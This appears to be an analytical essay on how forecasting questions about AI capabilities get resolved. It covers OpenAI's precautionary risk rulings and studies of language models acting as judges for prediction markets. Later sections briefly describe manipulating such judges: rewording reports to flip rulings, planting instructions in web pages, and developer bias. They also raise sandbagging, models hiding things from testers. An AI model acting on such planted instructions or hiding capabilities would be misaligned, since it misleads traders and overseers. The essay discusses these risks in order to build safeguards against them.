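A false alarm can restrict a model for no reason. The restrictions on Astra illustrate the harm this could do, although OpenAI did eventually judge that model to be Critical. OpenAI expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users may get a chance to review a flagged action, whereas in software built on OpenAI's API the task stops. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the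 computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Only a small group of testers could use Astra's full hacking skills at first, which reduced safety in one respect, because most defenders had to wait for a tool that could have helped them find their own flaws.

The usual reply, that a miss would be far worse, depends on how likely a dangerous model without safeguards is to cause severe harm, which nobody knows. Suppose severe harm would cost $200 billion and the chance is 1%. The expected cost of a miss is then $2 billion. If a false alarm costs $100 million, a miss is 20 times as costly and the cutoff is 4.8%. If the chance of harm is 0.1% instead, a miss is only twice as costly and the cutoff is 33%. These figures are invented, though $200 billion is in the range OpenAI's definition covers. People who agree about what a model can do could therefore disagree about whether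 to restrict it.

False alarms can be short. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a ruling on Astra. If further testing had cleared the model, the precaution would have delayed some work and the release. This is a reason to treat a precautionary "yes" as provisional and set a date to review it.

Precaution can also make a label less informative. Within weeks of ChatGPT agent's launch, OpenAI had applied almost the same precautionary wording to GPT-5, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. Suppose a company tests 20 models, each with a 10% chance of having some capability. With a cutoff of 4.8%, it labels all 20, although on average only two have the capability. Engineers can still use the label to choose safeguards, but it no longer identifies which models are dangerous. A company could avoid this by publishing its probability next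 to the label, or by using separate labels for models that have the capability and models that might.

The objection about commercial pressure is harder to answer. A company bears most of the harm from a false alarm, through lost sales and delayed products, while other people would bear most of the harm from a miss. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm but the company would bear only a tenth of it, a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm from the company's point of view. Its cutoff is then 33% instead of 4.8%. When the probability is between those figures, the company would benefit from a ruling that is bad for everyone else.

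OpenAI could also get that ruling without openly changing the cutoff, by lowering its estimate from 6% to 4%. Hardly anyone could show that the lower figure was wrong. OpenAI sets some warning scores before it runs its tests, which makes this harder, but the final ruling still depends on judgment. As with other judges who have an interest in the result, the best protection is probably for outsiders to publish their own estimate. To OpenAI's credit, its rulings on ChatGPT agent and Astra both went against its immediate commercial interest.

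### Declared capability and actual capability

A company's ruling is convenient for question writers to use, but it may not accurately measure what the company's models can do. The question "Will a developer declare that a model has reached threshold X?" can resolve "yes" because a developer made the declaration as a precaution, even though the answer to "Will a model have capability X?" may stay unproved for years.

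The best forecast for whether a developer will declare a capability can be far from the best forecast for a question about the capability itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a model will have some capability by the deadline. If one does, she expects the developer to declare it 90% of the time. If none does, she expects a precautionary declaration 40% of the time. Her forecast for the declaration is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%. If someone can prove only half of the real cases, a default of "no" lowers her forecast for the capability question to 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. Someone who read either number as the chance of the capability itself would be wrong by a factor of about two, too high with the first and too low with the second.

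OpenAI's statements in 2026 show how much depends on the verb in the question:

| Question | GPT-5.3-Codex and High, February | Astra and Critical, 7 August | Astra and Critical, 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI treat a model as having reached the level? | Yes | Arguable, because it tightened security but made no classification | Yes |
| Will OpenAI declare that a model has reached the level? | Arguable | No | Yes |
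| Will a model have the capability? | Unproved | Unproved | Probably, on OpenAI's evidence |

The February declaration is open to dispute because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worded it less carefully than the system card did. Fortune (2026) quotes his post calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company said in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence. A judge who relied on the post would resolve the question "yes", but one who relied on the system card might not.

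News reports can also mislead a judge. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) called the company's statement a "designation", but OpenAI designated Astra as Critical only on 1 September. For a question on whether OpenAI would designate a model as Critical by 31 August, the correct answer would have been "no", but someone who searched the news for "designation" could easily have resolved it "yes".

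If the question had been about the capability itself, the September evidence might have justified a "yes" for August. Astra already existed in August, but OpenAI was still working on it that month, so a judge would have had to find out which version the experts had tested.

A question writer can prevent most of these arguments by specifying which statements count. For example, the question could read, "Will OpenAI state before 1 January 2028 that one of its models meets its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement? A statement that it cannot rule this out, or that it is treating the model as Critical as a precaution, does not count." The question should also name the version of the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, so "Critical" may not mean the same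 thing in a later version.

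## Can language models settle the contested cases?

A platform could give a language model a question's criteria, let it search the web and ask it for the answer. In one large test, a group of models resolved about 95% of questions correctly, but the testers had first discarded every question whose wording looked unclear. In another test, when three models split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time.

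### How FutureSearch resolved 1,499 questions

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe the first of these tests. Their company, FutureSearch, used a system that works in five steps:

1. The team collected 2,500 texts, mostly recent news articles, with some notes on the revenue of large American companies.
2. AI agents with web access drew 14,073 rough ideas from these texts, and other agents turned each idea into a question with exact criteria.
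3. Further agents rated the questions. To survive, a question needed the top rating for quality, for clarity and for how easily an agent could resolve it. Removing duplicates then left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the total.
4. In January 2026, after the deadlines had passed, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each question separately. Two of them had the same prompt and the third had a different one.
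5. If the three didn't all agree, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker.

The system resolved 436 questions "yes" and 1,058 "no", and annulled five. The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions. Opus agreed with the Gemini majority in 74% of the disputes that had one and overrode it in the rest. All five annulments came from Opus. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept search snippets at face value, without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. The prompt may have contributed, since the published version calls for a true-or-false verdict and leaves any reason for annulment to a separate field on weaknesses.

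An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. The system had got four of them wrong, giving the opposite answer on two and failing to annul two others. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. At the forecaster's pace, a person would have needed about 325 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work, to resolve all 1,499 questions.

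The expert thought that three of the 100 questions deserved annulment, which gives an estimated rate of 3.9%, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus. Bosse and colleagues take this as a sign that their questions are at least as clear as human-written ones. The evidence is weak, because the interval around the 3.9% runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. Also, only one person checked these questions, while hundreds of forecasters with points at stake look hard for flaws in Metaculus questions. When outside forecasters read 149 of the generated questions, they rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

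### How often was the system wrong when its agents disagreed?

The 131 disputed questions make up 8.7% of the set, and the paper gives no error rate for them. A random sample of 100 would contain only about nine. The overall result of four errors in 100 is consistent with very different answers:

| Error rate when the three agents agreed | Implied error rate on the disputed questions |
|---|---|
| 4% | 4% |
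| 3% | 14% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 0% | 46% |

At the same pace, the expert could have checked all 131 disputed questions in about 28 hours, roughly seven hours more than the random sample took, though these would probably take longer than average. That check would have shown whether the tiebreaker was reliable enough to settle disputes. Opus and the Gemini majority gave different answers in about a quarter of the disputes, so one of them must have been wrong each time.

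Careful readers would probably have agreed about the criteria in most of those disputes. Some arose because an agent didn't find the evidence. One question was whether OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its list. The answer was in a database that the Gemini agents didn't search properly, and they resolved the question incorrectly after finding no news of such additions. Another question depended on what a government web page had shown during a particular period. Gemini looked at the current page, while Opus, depending on its prompt, either found archived copies or recognised that it couldn't verify the answer.

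Newer models should make fewer mistakes like these. But better research probably wouldn't settle whether the break-in at Hugging Face was "serious", because everyone can read the same reports. In its prompt, FutureSearch tells agents to be "extremely literal" and to put the criteria above any "reasonable interpretations of the question". That is good advice when the criteria contain a number, but an agent that reads "serious" literally must still choose between what a security researcher would mean by it and what a newspaper reader would.

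The filter had removed most questions with words like that. It can't have removed every question that would later be disputed, though, because events often create ambiguities that nobody could have seen in the text. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket markets, half of which had ended in a dispute, and asked whether each one had been disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

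### Three votes from one model

The Gemini agents' disagreements show why a platform shouldn't treat three runs of a model as three judges. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent on 100 or slightly more. So in 61 of the 131 disputes, the two identical agents agreed and outvoted the third. If the prompt had made no difference, each agent should have been outvoted in roughly 40 disputes.

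When two identical agents form a majority, their votes are therefore only partly independent. Changing the prompt exposes some errors that repeated runs would miss, but all three agents still share whatever Gemini learnt in training. They can agree on the same mistake, as they did about the Venezuelan sanctions, and the tiebreaker is then never called.

Using models from different developers should help more. Kota tested this in a Yale thesis, using models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already resolved. The thesis calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in its text and GPT-4o in its tables. All three models received the same web sources for each question, up to ten, so any difference in their answers came from how they processed the evidence.

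Each of the three models matched Kalshi's answer on 81% to 82% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. It was right 82.9% of the time, so pooling produced about a tenth of the expected gain. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where zero means no connection and one means identical mistakes.

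Agreement among the models was still informative, especially when they also reported high confidence:

| Vote of the three models | Questions | Majority was right | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, above-median confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Two to one | 211 | 57.8% | 89 |

When the models split, the majority was right about as often as answering "no" to every question in the set, which would have been right 59% of the time. If FutureSearch's disputed questions were as hard for its system as these were for the models here, they would account for nearly all of its 4% error rate. That is only a guess, since FutureSearch used stronger models and let them do their own research.

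A platform that sent only the split votes to a person would miss more than half of the errors, because the models were unanimous in 114 of the 203 wrong rulings. Kota therefore suggests resolving questions automatically only when the vote is unanimous and confident. A person would still have to resolve 53% of the questions, so this saves much less work than the overall accuracy suggests. Questions about AI might need even more human work, because the majority vote was right on 58% of the 50 questions about companies and on six of the ten about science and technology, though these samples are small.

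In many of the shared errors, the models in effect applied a default of "no" that the criteria didn't contain. One question asked whether the first budget bill of its kind to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. All three models derived cuts of about $825 billion from the sources, but they answered "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law, although it had. Evidence about AI incidents is often incomplete, so this default would push forecasts about them down in the same way as a written one.

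Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy in that version was only 76%, which Kota attributes to confident models talking others out of correct answers. The thesis's own counts don't support this explanation, because the models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 times for the worse and 43 times for the better. Their first answers must already have been several points less accurate than when they worked alone, which the debate can't explain. The experiment does give some reason to think that debate won't make a split vote reliable, since models that disagreed at first and then converged were right 57% of the time.

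### Models and markets that people disputed

Wen and colleagues ran a more direct test on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. They asked five models to rule on each market three times, using only information from before the token-holders' decision. Three models matched UMA's final ruling in 88% to 90% of cases, GPT-4o in 78%, and a version of GPT-4o built for web search in 71%.

These figures look far better than Kota's 58%, but the two sets of cases differ. Traders with large positions have reason to dispute answers that are plainly correct, so many of the 259 cases may have been easy. The researchers also relied on instructions to stop the models from using later reports, which often state the result. Matching UMA's ruling also doesn't prove that a model was correct. In the market on Zelenskyy's suit, a model would have matched by answering "no", whether or not that was the right answer. Wen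 and colleagues don't compare the models with a judge that always answers "no", which would have helped because Polymarket's rules lean strongly toward that answer.

Companies that run or supply resolution systems report similar accuracy and the same weakness on harder questions. Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, tested a GPT-4o system for Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchain programs. The system was right on 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes overall, 99.7% of those about sport and 84.3% of those about politics. It had trouble with questions that required ordering events or counting them over time, such as whether Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

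UMA has built its own bot. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) reports that the bot was about 78% accurate on all markets, and about 95% accurate excluding early and ambiguous cases. Some of that gap comes from answers given too soon, which waiting could fix. As of mid-2025, the bot posted its recommendations on X and didn't submit them to the oracle. UMA said it was aiming for a system in which "AI proposes and humans decide".

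UMA (2025) explains in a second article that the bot works in stages. One component sends questions about prices and sports scores to a program that fetches official data, and most other questions to a search tool that must cite its sources. A final component checks the answer and rejects it if the market price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome.

The price check catches some faulty data, but it is circular. A market's price is supposed to forecast the ruling, so a judge that defers to the price will tend to confirm whatever traders already expect. If traders have missed a report of an AI incident, "no" might trade at 95 cents, and the check would reject a "yes" based on the report. A trader could also exploit the check in a thinly traded market by buying enough shares to hold the price above 85 cents.

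### Choosing the model before trading starts

Cost is the clearest advantage of model judges. Kota puts a ruling by UMA's bot at about half a cent, while a disputed Polymarket market takes days to settle and ties up several bonds. A model also has no shares in the market. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes that each market fix the exact model, prompt and permitted sources before trading opens. Anyone who dislikes the arrangement can stay out. (The publisher is an investment firm with holdings in digital assets.)

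This would have prevented a dispute like the one over Strategy's bitcoin, where Polymarket added a note after the deadline. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for them if the model is predictable. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that language models aren't designed to give the same answer twice. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96% of markets, but GPT-4o did so for only 64%. Taking a majority over many runs would smooth out much of the variation between runs, but it wouldn't make the rulings more accurate, since even the model that matched UMA least often was consistent in 86% of markets.

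Hall doesn't discuss how companies could exploit a predictable judge. If everyone knows the model and the prompt, a company can run the judge on a draft of its own incident report, change "gained access to" to "briefly interacted with", and run it again until the answer is "no". It couldn't test drafts on a human council this way. But the same openness could help forecasters. A question writer could give the model 20 invented incidents and publish its rulings when the question opens, so that everyone knows how it will apply the word "serious". Having a panel of experts rule on the same incidents would cost far more.

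An interested party can also tamper with what the model reads. Hall mentions a market on territory in Ukraine that relied on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to influence the result. Traders could also plant stories in small news outlets or hide instructions to the model in a web page. Hall recommends using many independent sources, but after an AI incident there may be only one, because dozens of articles can repeat the same company blog post.

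Companies withdraw old models, so a question that resolves in 2046 can't depend on a model that only its developer can run. The platform could choose a model whose weights are public and keep a copy, but by 2046 its judge would be 20 years out of date.

### When the question is about the judge's developer

UMA gives "Which company has the best AI model by the end of August?" as an example of a complex question for its oracle. If Gemini ruled on it, Google would have trained both the judge and one of the candidates. As Hall says, a model has no money at stake, but its developer does. The developer also decides what the model learns and can often change the model without telling anyone. A model could also favour its developer without the developer intending it, for example because its training data contained many of the company's explanations of its own mistakes.

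This is a reason for caution but not proof of bias, since none of these studies set out to measure whether models favour their developers. A platform could easily test for it by giving a model a fixed file of evidence about an incident, swapping "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" throughout, and seeing whether the ruling changes. The model would have to work without web access, or it would find the real names.

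A platform can easily leave out the developer's model when a question concerns one company. On a panel of three, the other two models would rule, and a person would decide if they disagreed. But the invented question about AI agents causing "serious harm" concerns the whole industry, and every major developer might prefer a "no". Questions about sandbagging are harder still, because if the evidence suggests that models hide things from the people who test them, a platform can't simply trust a model's ruling on whether they do.

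Publishing the agents' reasoning lets outsiders check it. FutureSearch's prompt requires each agent to list its links and exact searches, and to point out the weakest steps in its argument. A reader who saw that the agents had looked only for news about the Venezuelan sanctions, and never opened the official list, could quickly spot the error.

There must then be a right to appeal to a person who can overturn the ruling. It should cover unanimous rulings as well as split ones, because Vass and colleagues doubt that pooling models can remove their shared biases, and Kota's 114 unanimous errors support that doubt. The person who hears the appeal should look at the evidence before reading the model's reasoning, because a model can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. The FutureSearch prompt, for example, asks for an argument that would convince somebody who had just lost a lot of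 money on the question.
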